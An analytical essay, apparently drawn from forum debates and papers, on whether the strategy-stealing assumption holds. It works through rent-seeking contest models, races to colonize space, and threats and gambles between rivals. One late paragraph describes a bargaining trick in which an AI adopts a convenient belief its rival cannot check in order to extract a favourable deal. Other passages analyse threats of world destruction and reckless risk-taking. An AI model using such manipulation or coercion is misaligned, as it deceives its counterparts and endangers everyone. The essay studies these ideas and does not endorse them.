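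Other participants disagreed about how people use the idea. One thought it weird that people often cite the assumption as if it were a theorem, when even Christiano's original version was hesitant. Another had the impression that people who invoke it mostly want to find specific reasons why it fails in a given situation and work out how much those reasons matter. This participant also noted that many of the failures Christiano lists have nothing to do with the unit-sum condition, and counted only two that do, the same number as in Finnveden's scheme.

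The assumption therefore serves as a kind of checklist, and some people had valued it that way for years. In the review of 2019 posts on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, Evan Hubinger nominated Christiano's post because the ways in which strategy-stealing fails "shed real light on the problems that we need to solve". A reviewer who posts as TurnTrout also liked it, but called the list of failures a "grab-bag of considerations" and wanted more about what they have in common.

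The list works well as a checklist for share, but it is much less useful for the total, and adding more items of the same kind wouldn't fix that. Each item is supposed to be a reason why people might be unable to match a rival. If everyone matches everyone else and they ruin themselves in the process, strategy-stealing has worked perfectly, so that outcome wouldn't belong on the list.

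## Two owners contesting a second galaxy

Greenblatt guessed that competitors would burn few resources even without negotiating. When another participant agreed, Dai replied with a very small model in which the players match each other perfectly and still lose much of what they had.

Two players, A and B, each own half of one galaxy, and nobody owns a second galaxy nearby. Each player can burn part of what they own to compete for the second galaxy, and gets a fraction of it equal to their fraction of everything burned. If A burns cA and B burns cB, A ends up with

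U = (0.5 − cA) + cA/(cA + cB)

The first term is what A has left of the first galaxy, and the second is what A wins of the new one. B's result has the same form.

If the players burned nothing and split the new galaxy evenly, each would end up with a whole galaxy. But then either of them could burn a tiny amount and take all of the new galaxy, so both will burn something. Each player wants to burn more as long as the extra burning gains more than it uses up. The gain per unit burned is the slope of the second term, cB/(cA + cB)², which is 1/(4c) if both players burn the same amount c. If both burn 0.1, extra burning gains 2.5 times what it uses up, so both want to burn more. If both burn 0.4, it gains only 0.625 times what it uses up, so both want to burn less. The equilibrium is at c = 0.25, where extra burning gains exactly what it uses up.

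So each player burns half of what they own, which leaves each with 0.25 galaxies. Each then wins half of the new galaxy and ends up with 0.75. Their shares are still one half each, but together they hold 1.5 galaxies out of a possible 2, so a quarter of the total is gone.

### A rent-seeking contest

Dai's model is a standard one in the economics of rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture wealth instead of producing more of it, for example by lobbying for a monopoly. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a model in which several players compete for a prize. In its simplest version, each player's chance of winning equals their fraction of the total spending.

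Dickson (2018), in *Rent seeking incentives in share contests*, notes that one can read such a contest as one player winning everything, with a probability that depends on spending, or as the players dividing the prize. Dai's formula uses the second reading. Players who care only about their average result would burn the same amount under either reading, but if one player won everything, the winner would end up with 1.25 and the loser with 0.25, instead of 0.75 each.

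In the simplest version of this contest, n equal players competing for a prize V each spend (n−1)V/n² (Leininger 2019, *Is it really Overdissipation?*). Together they spend (n−1)/n of the prize's value, which is half for two players, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that everyone in such a symmetric contest would gain from a ban on it, because their spending only keeps their chances where they were.

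Suppose Christiano's hundred equal parties each own 0.01 of the first galaxy. If they all act separately, then by the formula each burns 0.0099, nearly everything it has, and ends up with 0.0101. An even split without burning would have given each 0.02. Every party still has a 1% share of what remains, but almost half of the two galaxies has been burned.

The waste is worse if the players care about being ahead. Leininger also considers players who maximize the difference between their own result and the average result of the others. In Dai's model, two such players would each burn the whole 0.5 they own, together burning as much as the new galaxy is worth. At the ordinary equilibrium of 0.25, burning slightly more barely reduces a player's own total but takes some of the new galaxy from the other player. A player who wants a lead would therefore burn more, even though one who only wants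 resources would not.

Evolution can favour this kind of spite, because a strategy can spread in a small population if its users end up better off than everyone else, even if they are poorer than they could have been. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, found that contestants who behave this way can together spend more than the prize is worth.

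Leininger notes that these relative results always add up to zero. Dai's contest is therefore a zero-sum game for players who want only to be ahead. The theory behind strategy-stealing fits these players well, but they end up with equal shares of one galaxy instead of two.

### Ninety-nine against one

Now suppose a large side owns 0.99 of the first galaxy and a small side owns 0.01, as in Christiano's opening example. Otherwise the rules stay the same.

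According to Corchón's formula for a prize of 1, a player whose rival burns c does best to burn √c − c. If the small side burns all of its 0.01, the large side does best to burn 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. Against 0.09, the small side would do best to burn 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, but it has only 0.01, so it burns everything. In equilibrium, the large side burns 0.09 and the small side burns 0.01. The large side keeps 0.90 of the first galaxy and wins 0.90 of the second, and the small side wins the other 0.10.

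The large side could instead copy its rival in proportion, which means burning everything as well, or ignore the contest. The small side burns its whole 0.01 in the first three rows here.

| What the large side does | Large side burns | Large side ends with | Small side ends with | Total | Large side's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in proportion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Plays its best reply | 0.09 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 94.7% |
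| Ignores the contest | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 49.7% |
| Agrees to a proportional split, with no burning | 0 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 99% |

Copying keeps the large side's share at 99%, as expected under the strategy-stealing assumption. If the small side burns everything, the large side must do the same to keep that share, and burning any other amount leaves it with a smaller one. But copying then leaves the large side with 0.99 galaxies, the same amount it would have had if it had done nothing and let its rival take the whole second galaxy.

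Compared with copying, the best reply lowers the large side's share by about four percentage points but leaves it with 0.81 more galaxies. The last few points of share take the most galaxies to gain. If the large side burned 0.5 galaxies, it would have 98.7% of the total and hold 1.47 galaxies. To reach 99%, it would lose another 0.48.

So protecting the share and maximizing welfare require different strategies here, at least if the large side wants as many resources as possible. A group that feared what its rival would do with a larger share might reasonably give up some resources to prevent that. But it would have to care a great deal about whether the rival had 0.10 or 0.01 of a galaxy to give up 0.81 of a galaxy itself.

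As in the raiding game, the large side can do this well only if it acts as a single player. If it were 99 separate parties, each acting in its own interest, the formula for a hundred equal players would apply, and they would hold about 1.00 in total, almost the same as if they had deliberately copied.

### Copying as a deterrent

Proportional copying has an advantage that the table doesn't show: it would protect both the share and the total if the small side knew in advance that the large side would burn 99 times whatever it burned. The small side could then never win more than 1% of the new galaxy, so it would gain nothing by burning more than the smallest possible amount. The large side would therefore have little to copy, and the result would be very close to the last row, with 1.98 for the large side and 0.02 for the small one.

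The threat works only if the small side believes it. Once the small side has burned its 0.01, the large side gets 1.80 by playing its best reply and 0.99 by carrying out the threat, so it has a strong reason to back down unless it has bound itself beforehand. In Dai's model the two sides choose at the same time, so neither can wait to see what the other does.

Without such a commitment, the small side gets 0.10 from a contest, five times the 0.02 it would get under a proportional split. The large side gets 0.18 less than under that split: 0.08 goes to the small side, and the two sides used up the other 0.10 in the contest. The small side would therefore refuse any agreement that gave it less than 0.10, including a proportional split.

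### The paradox of power

The small side burns all it has and the large side burns about 9%. The economist Jack Hirshleifer thought this pattern was common in conflicts. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), he observed that poorer contestants often improve their position relative to richer ones, although one might expect the strong to get stronger. He argued that this happens because poorer contestants have good reason to put relatively more into fighting. He used this to explain, among other things, why politics redistributes income from rich to poor.

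In the galaxy contest, the small side has little to lose by fighting, and the prize is a whole galaxy. The large side wins most of the new galaxy with the first few units it burns, so each further unit gains it less.

Dai's model is fairly favorable to the large side, because neither side can take what the other keeps of the first galaxy. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a model less favorable to that side, in which players divide their resources between production and weapons and contest everything they produce. Suppose two equally productive players start with 0.7 and 0.3. Each puts 0.25 into weapons, which is 36% of the richer player's resources and 83% of the poorer player's. Together they produce 0.5, and each gets half of that. Hirshleifer called this complete levelling the strong form of the paradox of power; in the weak form, the gap only narrows.

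The strong form requires that the players aren't too unequal; in this version of the model, the poorer player must have more than a third as much as the richer one. If they start with 0.99 and 0.01, the poorer player puts everything into weapons and the richer one puts in 0.09, as in the galaxy contest. They end up with 0.81 and 0.09. The richer player's share falls from 99% to 90%, whereas it fell only to 94.7% when the first galaxy was safe. The richer player also ends up with less than it started with, since there is no new galaxy to make up for the losses.

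Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested a model of this kind on 279 people in 24 experiments, partly to see whether they would play the equilibrium or cooperate to produce a larger income for the group. The results were overwhelmingly closer to the equilibrium, with some drift towards cooperation. The drift was stronger when people kept the same partner across rounds, and the researchers thought the players might be learning to cooperate. The results support the prediction that people waste resources in such a contest, although laboratory experiments with small sums are weak evidence about how owners of galaxies would behave.

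### How decisive is burning?

In Dai's model, a player who burns twice as much as the other gets twice as much of the new galaxy. The general version of Tullock's model raises each player's spending to a power m, which economists call the decisiveness of the contest, so A's share is cA^m/(cA^m + cB^m). A player who burns twice as much as a single rival gets 59% of the prize if m is a half, 67% if m is 1 (as in Dai's model), and 80% if m is 2.

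Together, n equal players burn m(n−1)/n of the prize if m, the contest's decisiveness, is at most n/(n−1). Two equal owners therefore waste half as much if the contest is half as decisive. The unequal case is less simple. This table assumes that the large side plays its best reply and competes as a single contender.

| Decisiveness m | Two equal owners burn in total | Each equal owner ends with | Owners of 0.99 and 0.01 burn in total | They end with | Large side's share |
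|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.10 | 1.65 and 0.25 | 87.0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1.80 and 0.10 | 94.7% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 1.90 and 0.03 | 98.5% |

If the contest is less decisive, equal owners both lose less. In the unequal contest, the large side does worse because its wealth counts for less. When m is a half, the small side wins a quarter of the new galaxy, and the waste hardly changes. The large side would prefer a very decisive contest. When m is 3, it ends up with 99.3% of the total, slightly more than the 99% it started with. This agrees with Hirshleifer, who found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only if conflict is decisive enough.

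Copying in proportion is also less reliable when m is a half. If the large side burned all its 0.99 as a single contender, it would get only 91% of the new galaxy. To get 99%, it would have to enter as 99 separate contenders, each burning 0.01, as in Taylor's proof. In Dai's version, where m is 1, the large side gets the same share whether or not it divides itself up.

In real contests, lobbyists and others often spend far less than the value of what they are competing for, which *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson, 2022) describes as the "Tullock paradox". A low m might be one reason. In laboratory contests, however, people tend to overspend. So the formula shows how waste can arise between sensible players, but it doesn't reliably predict how much they will waste.

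Decisiveness also matters for whether such a rivalry can last. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) concludes that anarchy is sustainable only if extra fighting brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone has enough income to survive. In Dai's unequal contest, the large side would presumably welcome a breakdown in its favour.

### When nobody burns anything

The model has a peculiar feature even when m changes. If one player burns nothing, the other can take the entire new galaxy by burning a tiny amount. Peace is therefore never an equilibrium, however little there is to gain from a larger fight.

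Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considered this a crucial flaw, since in reality rivals sometimes leave each other alone and sometimes surrender without losing everything. He proposed making success depend on the difference between the amounts spent, so that A gets 1/(1 + e^(k(cB − cA))), where k measures how much a given difference matters. He thought Tullock's ratio suits something like a featureless battlefield with full information, while the difference suits conflicts in which the weaker side can hide and the winner gets tired or distracted.

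Suppose k is 4 and the prize is again a galaxy. If one player burns nothing and the other burns 0.25, the second player gets 73% of the new galaxy instead of half. That player gains 0.23 but has burned 0.25, so they end up worse off than if they had burned nothing. The same is true of any other amount. Two equal owners therefore burn nothing, split the new galaxy and end up with 1 each, without any agreement.

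With holdings of 0.99 and 0.01, the two sides also burn nothing and split the new galaxy evenly, ending up with 1.49 and 0.51. The total is intact, but the large side has only 74.5% of it and is worse off than in Dai's wasteful contest, where it got 1.80. Preventing waste does not guarantee welfare if the peaceful outcome ignores how much each side owns.

### Recovering the costs and holding the ground

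Dai's model assumes that everything the owners spend is lost. They can lose just as much even if some of the spending is useful afterwards, for example because the ships that claim a star can also help to develop it. Suppose each of two equal owners gets back half of what they spend. Each unit spent then loses them only half a unit, so each of them spends twice as much, which is everything they have. Each still loses 0.25 and ends up with 0.75.

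This follows from a general formula in Corchón, in which the total that equal players spend on a contest doesn't depend on the price of a unit of effort. His survey also covers prizes that grow with spending. If every unit the two owners spent added half a unit to the new galaxy, they would again spend everything and end up with 0.75 each.

The hope is justified only if the owners run out of resources to spend. If they got back 80% of their spending, each would want to spend 1.25 but would have only 0.5. Each would spend all of it, lose 0.1, and end up with 0.9.

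An advantage for one side reduces the waste more reliably. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe contests in which one side's spending counts for more, typically because that side is defending. Suppose two owners are equal except that each unit one burns counts nine times as much as a unit the other burns. Each burns only 0.09, because the advantaged owner has little need to burn more and the disadvantaged owner has little hope of winning. Together they waste 0.18 instead of 0.50, but the advantaged owner ends up with 1.31 and the other with 0.51, so the disadvantaged owner's share drops to 28%.

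If the large side in the unequal contest has this ninefold advantage, its share and the total left over both increase. The large side burns 0.03 galaxies instead of 0.09 and ends up with 1.92, which is 98.3% of what remains. The small side still burns everything it has, but wins only 0.03.

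## The race to settle space

Dai's galaxy contest assumes that burning more resources wins more, but whether this is true for real stars depends mostly on physics. If it is, competitors could waste much of the reachable universe while each keeps the same share. If burning more than some small amount wins nothing extra, the total is fairly safe from this kind of waste, even without an agreement.

Dai's pessimism comes from Robin Hanson. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson worked out how colonists would behave if they had been spreading from star to star for a very long time. He wanted to help people search for alien civilizations by predicting what a region of space would look like after colonists had passed through it.

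### Seeds and oases

Space in the model is nearly empty apart from "oases", such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. A colony that grows for longer can build more seeds. It can also build faster or tougher ones, which matters because dust and cosmic rays destroy many seeds on the way.

Hanson calculates how many seeds a colony can expect to deliver to the next region:

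G = R/(C × A)

R is the resources available to the colony, C is the resources each seed uses, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. For example, a colony with a million units of resources could launch 100,000 seeds that use 10 units each. If one in a thousand survived, 100 would arrive.

Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. He also assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies can act on their values independently, and that colonization has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the leading edge.

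Suppose every colony at the leading edge delivers 100 seeds. One colony could launch sooner or build faster seeds, deliver only 50, and still have a number of descendants that grows with each generation. These descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge, until others overtook them in the same way. The process stops only when G has fallen to 1, because a lineage that went any faster would die out. By then, a frontier colony has given up all its potential growth in numbers for speed, and on average only one of the seeds it launches survives to found another colony.

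This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it. Colonists who would rather stay and build a civilization can do so, but the descendants of those who move on will reach the empty oases first. Hanson expects that those who fall behind will mostly keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the frontier instead of settling down.

A group with other values could keep its place at the leading edge by copying the frontier strategy. But it would have to spend its resources on speed like everyone else, and could use them for other purposes only once it stopped racing.

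### What the first wave leaves behind

Hanson compares colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". Frontier colonists only want resources that support rapid growth. Capturing most of a star's light, or extracting much of its mass, may take too long to be worthwhile for them.

This mattered to Hanson because astronomers see so many unused resources. He cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. In his model, colonists could have passed by long ago and left most of these resources untouched.

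So the model predicts less destruction than the paper's title suggests. If most of a star's value lies in its mass and its future light, most of the total value could survive. Hanson mentions that a slower wave of colonists with different preferences might follow the first wave and use what it left, though he doesn't analyse this carefully.

He also never estimated what fraction of all resources the first wave would burn. One participant in the 2026 discussion pointed out that it could be less than a millionth, for instance if colonists used only the starlight emitted while they were racing. If a star shines for ten billion years and a colony uses all its light for a thousand years before moving on, it has used a ten-millionth of the total.

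Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, described the lives of our descendants in a million years, and gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of those descendants. That is enough to take the scenario seriously, but it isn't a forecast that most of the universe will develop this way.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, replied to Hanson in 2012 by imagining two civilizations that start expanding from nearby places at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts inevitably won nearly everything, people with good values could do little about it.

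Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at close to the maximum speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start using resources for welfare. He made this strategy-stealing argument seven years before Christiano's post.

The Eudaimonians are at a disadvantage because their probes have to carry instructions for what to do afterwards. But any probe needs a huge store of technical and astronomical information, and Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might slow the Eudaimonians' probes by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Random events such as meteorite impacts would matter far more.

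Even this handicap would eventually be decisive in an endless universe, but the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so selection can act over only a few billion light-years. Shulman also doubted Hanson's assumption that values would mutate much on the way, because computers can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors.

These arguments imply that the Eudaimonians would keep their share. On the total resources that would remain, Shulman argued that burning resources to expand faster brings less benefit as the universe fills up, because fewer places are left to win. The Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last oases they colonized, and could cut back well before then. He accepted that they would also burn resources earlier on, wherever this made them noticeably faster. He did not estimate how much they would burn, so his reply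 makes a total loss unlikely but does not rule out a large one.

Hanson agreed in the comments that a patient group could do this if it controlled much of the initial frontier, but thought it would need "a lot of foresight and self-control". Someone replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient.

Another commenter worried that the probes themselves might be sentient, and that running out of energy might feel to them like starving to death. The race could then cause a great deal of suffering before anyone created happy lives. The reply was that probes would consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation. This seems a fairly good answer for probes in flight, but a weaker one for the societies that might grow up around launch sites.

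### How much speed is worth buying

Both Hanson's model and Shulman's reply leave open how much speed colonists can gain by burning more resources. Anders Sandberg studied this question at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford. In *Space races* (2018), he considered a civilization that could turn matter entirely into energy and use it to launch probes that replicate at their destinations.

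A probe of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At half the speed of light, γ is 1.15, so the probe needs energy equal to 15% of mc², the energy in its own mass. As v approaches c, γ and the energy needed grow without limit.

The last column of this table shows how much of the universe colonists could reach, compared with what they could reach at the speed of light. It assumes they stop to refuel often enough to make up for the speed they lose as the universe expands.

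| Speed | Energy needed (multiples of mc²) | Years to travel a million light-years | Volume within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.15 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |
| 0.9c | 1.29 | 1,111,111 | 72.9% |
| 0.99c | 6.09 | 1,010,101 | 97.0% |
| 0.999c | 21.4 | 1,001,001 | 99.7% |
| 0.9999c | 69.7 | 1,000,100 | 99.97% |

Going from 0.9c to 0.99c takes an extra 4.8 units of energy and adds 24 percentage points of volume. The next step, to 0.999c, takes 15.3 units and adds less than 3 points, which is about three times the energy for about a ninth of the gain. A civilization with no rivals would soon stop using more energy to go faster.

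It could also get close to the maximum with very few resources. Sandberg counts about 10²² stars in the reachable universe. At 0.963c, where γ is 3.7, the mass of a single solar system would be enough to send about 54,000 tonnes of probes to each star. The paper gives a tenth of this, but its own formula and its figures for smaller regions imply the higher number. Even at 0.9999c, one solar system would be enough to send about 2,800 tonnes to each star. With perfect engines, about 20 tonnes of that would be payload and the rest would be fuel for slowing down.

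Sandberg had shown in earlier work with Stuart Armstrong that colonists could send probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and from there to every star in it. With a couple of long hops instead of Hanson's many short ones, selection would have far fewer generations to change anyone's values.

### Racing a rival

When there is a rival, however, a small gain in speed can matter a lot. A probe travelling at 0.999c reaches a star a million light-years away about 9,100 years before a probe travelling at 0.99c. If the first side to arrive gets the star, the other side gets nothing, even if it is only slightly slower.

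Sandberg finds that if two groups start from the same place at the same time and each knows what the other is doing, the group with more resources wins everything, because it can send the same probes to the same places and use its extra resources to make them faster. This race is an extremely decisive version of the galaxy contest, so a majority that copies its rival can get much more than its proportional share.

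The weaker group can still win by surprise, for example by sending fewer, faster probes to a few desirable places. Or it can seize nearby resources first and use them to launch faster probes later. In Sandberg's example, the stronger group has 80% of a solar system's resources and takes 240 years to travel 200 light-years at 0.83c. The weaker group can only reach 0.55c at first, but it arrives after 214 years if it gathers resources on the way. The stronger group can prevent this by claiming the nearby resources itself, if it understands the strategy in time.

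Physics limits how fast a probe can go. Interstellar gas hits a fast probe like a beam of protons, and Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12, or 0.997c. A long, thin probe could reach a γ of 96. Once both sides reach the limit, neither can get ahead by making its probes faster.

Speed alone can't use up much of the universe, even if the limit is far higher. Suppose a group wants to send a one-tonne payload at a γ of 100 million, the point at which photons left over from the early universe begin to cause serious trouble. With perfect engines, and counting the fuel needed to stop, each launch would use about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, a hundred-billionth of the Sun's mass. A group would have to send enormous numbers of probes, or very heavy ones, to use up a large part of a star's value in the race to reach it.

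### More ships instead of faster ones

This is roughly where the 2026 exchange under *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* ended up. Greenblatt expected little waste because a very small fraction of resources is enough to send "an absurd number of probes" at close to maximal speed, so burning more resources wouldn't help.

Dai first replied with an argument from a language model that matched his own understanding. Because energy needs rise without limit near the speed of light, the argument went, colonizers would have to turn almost all the mass and energy around them into propulsion. The premise is right, but the calculation for a one-tonne payload shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Another participant objected that the argument wasn't nearly quantitative enough, and that after some number of nines, adding another to a speed of 0.99…9c gives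 no meaningful advantage. This participant added that colonists need time to turn matter into speed, so the frontier may be far away by the time they have stopped somewhere and harvested the matter.

Dai conceded that his reply hadn't been conclusive and made a much better argument. Even if extra speed is useless, he said, colonizers can probably still gain by sending more colony ships, with warships to escort them. Sandberg makes an exception for the same situation. Competitors who are all at the speed limit may gamble by launching huge numbers of probes as "lottery tickets", which can in principle consume any amount of resources. If each side's chance of landing first equals its fraction of the probes, the race for each star has the same form as Dai's galaxy contest, and two equal sides would together use up half of the star's value.

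A side with a head start would have less reason to launch so many probes. But over a billion light-years, a difference in probe speed of one part in a hundred million can cancel a ten-year head start. Chance could therefore largely decide many races, unless one side launched much earlier or had noticeably faster probes.

Dai also questioned whether colonists could jump straight across the universe. If they couldn't compete beyond, say, ten times the usual distance between neighbouring galaxies, they would have to advance in stages. If they could also convert a star to energy quickly, perhaps with small black holes, colonies along the way would have the fuel and the motive to compete for the next set of galaxies. That would restore many of the generations that long jumps remove from Hanson's model.

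Sandberg's calculations give some support for stops along the way. Because the universe is expanding, a probe launched at 0.5c can get only about 4.0 billion light-years away if it never refuels, but 7.5 billion if it stops to accelerate again every billion years. The benefit is smaller at higher speeds, and a single probe needs little fuel, so the stops don't imply much waste in themselves, though they do give competitors more opportunities for waste.

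The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* describes a more wasteful method, in which probes gather matter and replicate without stopping. The matter they collect isn't moving with them, so to bring some of it up to speed, they must throw the rest backwards. With a perfect engine, a probe travelling at 0.99c would keep about a fourteenth of what it picked up, and at 0.999c about a forty-fifth. The post raises the concern that competing probes would burn a large part of the reachable universe as rocket fuel.

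A commenter replied that a probe going straight at 0.99c would beat one that made detours for fuel at 0.999c. The author thought a probe might find enough fuel directly in its path to avoid detours. The loss would be as large as the author feared only if the probes also swept up a large fraction of all matter, and the post doesn't show that they could. The author was also unsure whether the energy in the exhaust would really be lost.

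The participant who had studied Hanson's papers once thought that settling the galaxy without coordination would probably squander most of its resources, but had since lowered the probability to about 30%. One reason was that colonists could probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops. The participant thought that needing many hops was a bit more of a problem between galaxies, and that sending ever more ships to fight over each system might also waste resources. There were no strong arguments either way yet.

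That reading of the evidence seems fair. Greenblatt has the stronger argument about speed, but the dispute over numbers of ships is unresolved, because nobody in the exchange calculated how much an extra ship improves the chance of winning a star.

### Rivals who want to burn

The competitors discussed so far burn resources only to gain something else. Shulman's Locusts, for example, burned them where this helped them expand. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), considers rivals whose goal is the burning itself. Greenblatt doubted that many parties would have these locust-like values.

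Carlsmith imagines a locust that arrives in a new galaxy and burns it to reach the next one 1% faster. Even an AI that only wanted paperclips wouldn't do this, because it needs galaxies to make paperclips from. People could keep up with the locust by copying it, but they would destroy the galaxies they were competing for. They also couldn't make a deal with it to stop, because it would rather burn the galaxy than save it. Carlsmith therefore treats locusts as a failure of strategy-stealing, separate from ordinary waste that all the parties would like to avoid.

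A large side could quickly lose its lead if the galaxy contest were repeated. Suppose a locust starts with 0.01 of a galaxy and always burns everything it has to win part of the next one. If the large side played its best reply for each galaxy separately, the locust would win 10% of the first new galaxy, 32% of the second, 56% of the third and 75% of the fourth. The large side could hold the locust at 1% by copying it, but would then burn as much as it won each time, as in the single contest.

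This is true only if extra burning keeps winning territory. If it only increases speed, the locust soon can't gain any further advantage, since going 1% faster than a rival already travelling at 0.9901c would exceed the speed of light. Carlsmith says the danger depends on the physics of space colonization, on which he isn't an expert.

Carlsmith also admits that the example is "a little cheat-sy", because he can choose any value system he likes as the rival. The process that produces real competitors may never produce locusts. But he sees some pressure towards locust-like values, since agents who come to value growth or power for its own sake may have an advantage over those who value it only as a means. The obvious remedy is to stop anyone from creating locusts or letting them grow, but the control this might require also frightens him.

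In a comment under the talk, Greenblatt questioned the claim that locusts would probably burn much of the galaxy's resources. He put the probability that space combat favours defence at perhaps 80%, and concluded that doing nothing about locusts might lose about 20% of the value in expectation. This estimate assumes that all the value is lost if combat doesn't favour defence, and almost none if it does.

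Greenblatt used "defence being dominant" to mean roughly that whoever gets to resources first can defend them with little effort. The argument for this in the comments is that things in space are far apart, so attackers have to use far more resources than defenders. One counterargument is that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge quickly enough. Another is that locusts might be able to set off destructive chain reactions, such as making stars explode. Greenblatt put vacuum decay in a separate category because it wins nobody any resources.

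Sandberg gives another reason to expect defence to succeed. Owners who can turn matter into energy can threaten to destroy their resources before an invader gets them, so an invader who wanted those resources would end up with a loss. But this wouldn't deter a locust, which might be happy to see the resources destroyed.

If defence is weak, owners could lose a great deal even without a war. Sandberg notes that most of the value of resources may come from using them in the very far future, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. The main reason is that the universe will be much colder then, so the same energy will support far more computation. Owners who feared an attack might use everything quickly to get at least some value from it.

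Strong defence, though, increases the incentive to race, because whoever arrives first can keep what it claims. Hanson's model already assigns each oasis to whoever lands there first and leaves out differences in how hard it is to defend. So Greenblatt's 80% estimate covers fighting over stars that somebody already owns, not the resources competitors would use up racing to the empty ones. For that, he relies on his view that fast probes need few resources.

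In another comment on the talk, Greenblatt himself raised the related problem that a race to launch probes could put people who want to reflect first at a disadvantage. A short delay needn't set them back if they can use it to improve their probes. By Sandberg's formula, a probe launched a year later can catch up over a billion light-years if it is faster by a billionth of the speed of light. But once everyone's probes are as fast as they can be, people who spend another year reflecting give others a year's head start.

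## Threats and gambles that a cautious side cannot copy

In the race for the stars, a large side that copies its rival can usually keep its share, even if it wastes a lot, but a threat can take that share away. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines a group with 1% of the world's resources that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. If the others believe the threat and give in, their share falls from 99% to 50%, although nobody has destroyed anything.

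The other 99 groups could make the same threat. But a hundred groups can't each have half the world, and if they all carried out their threats, nothing would be left, so the 99 groups' 99% share would be worthless.

The threat also suits a small group much better than a large one. Suppose each side cares only about its expected share of the world. If a group with 1% might get 50% by making the threat, the gamble makes sense as long as the chance of destruction is below 98%, because a 2% chance of getting 50% is worth as much as a certain 1%. A group with 99% could win at most one more percentage point, so the gamble makes sense only if the chance of destruction is below 1%.

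The 99% side does better to refuse if it thinks the small group is less than 49.5% likely to carry out the threat, because it then expects more than the half of the world it would keep by giving in. Smaller demands can succeed with less credible threats. If the small group asked for 10% of the world instead of half, a chance of about 9% would be enough to make giving in worthwhile, and if it asked for 2%, about 1% would be enough.

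The small group would lose everything it has by carrying out the threat, so the others might reasonably suspect a bluff. But people who want a barren universe wouldn't be bluffing. They can make a believable demand if they would prefer half the world to a barren universe, but no deal is possible if they prefer destruction to anything the others could offer.

Christiano is unsure how serious such threats are, and Finnveden's comment on the post says only that their outcomes would be unpredictable.

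Dai suggested a bargaining trick that relies on the other side copying. An AI looks for a claim that, if true, would make it likely to win a future war, and that its rival can't ask its own human about. It adopts a strong belief in the claim, waits for the rival to copy that belief, and then asks for a very favourable deal. Christiano wasn't sure he had understood this, but he repeated that aligned AI wouldn't literally copy its rival. That seems to answer this trick, but not the plain threat of destruction, which doesn't depend on copying.

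### Recklessness

A reckless party can try to get ahead by gambling with everyone's future, without threatening anyone. Suppose a shortcut has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise raises a small party's share of it from 1% to 2%. The small party's expected share rises from 1% to 1.8%, while everyone else's falls from 99% to 88.2%.

Christiano thinks recklessness is a minor problem because extinction is much harder to cause by accident than on purpose. That is a reason to expect smaller risks, but it doesn't make the shortcut any less attractive to a small party, which would bear only a small part of the loss.

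Small or losing parties may also gamble because of their position rather than their temperament. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, while those who were behind had stronger incentives to take risks. Participants' general liking for risk did not significantly predict their unsafe choices once the state of the race was taken into account. The risk in the experiment fell on the person who took it. People might be more careful with a risk to everyone, or less careful because others would bear most of the loss.

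### Dai's button game

A small game that Dai made up in 2026 shows how a cautious player can lose without a fight. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each assigns a value of 3 to their own victory and 0 to a disaster in which both lose. B also assigns 0 to A's victory, but A cares about more than winning and assigns 2 to B's victory.

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B gets the same three options, but pressing now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

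We can solve the game by working backwards from the last decision. B expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing and nothing from surrendering, so B would press. A can foresee this and must choose between the following results.

| A's choice | What follows | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | A wins or both lose | 1.8 | 0 |
| Pass | B presses, then B wins or both lose | 1.2 | 1.8 |
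| Surrender | B wins | 2 | 3 |

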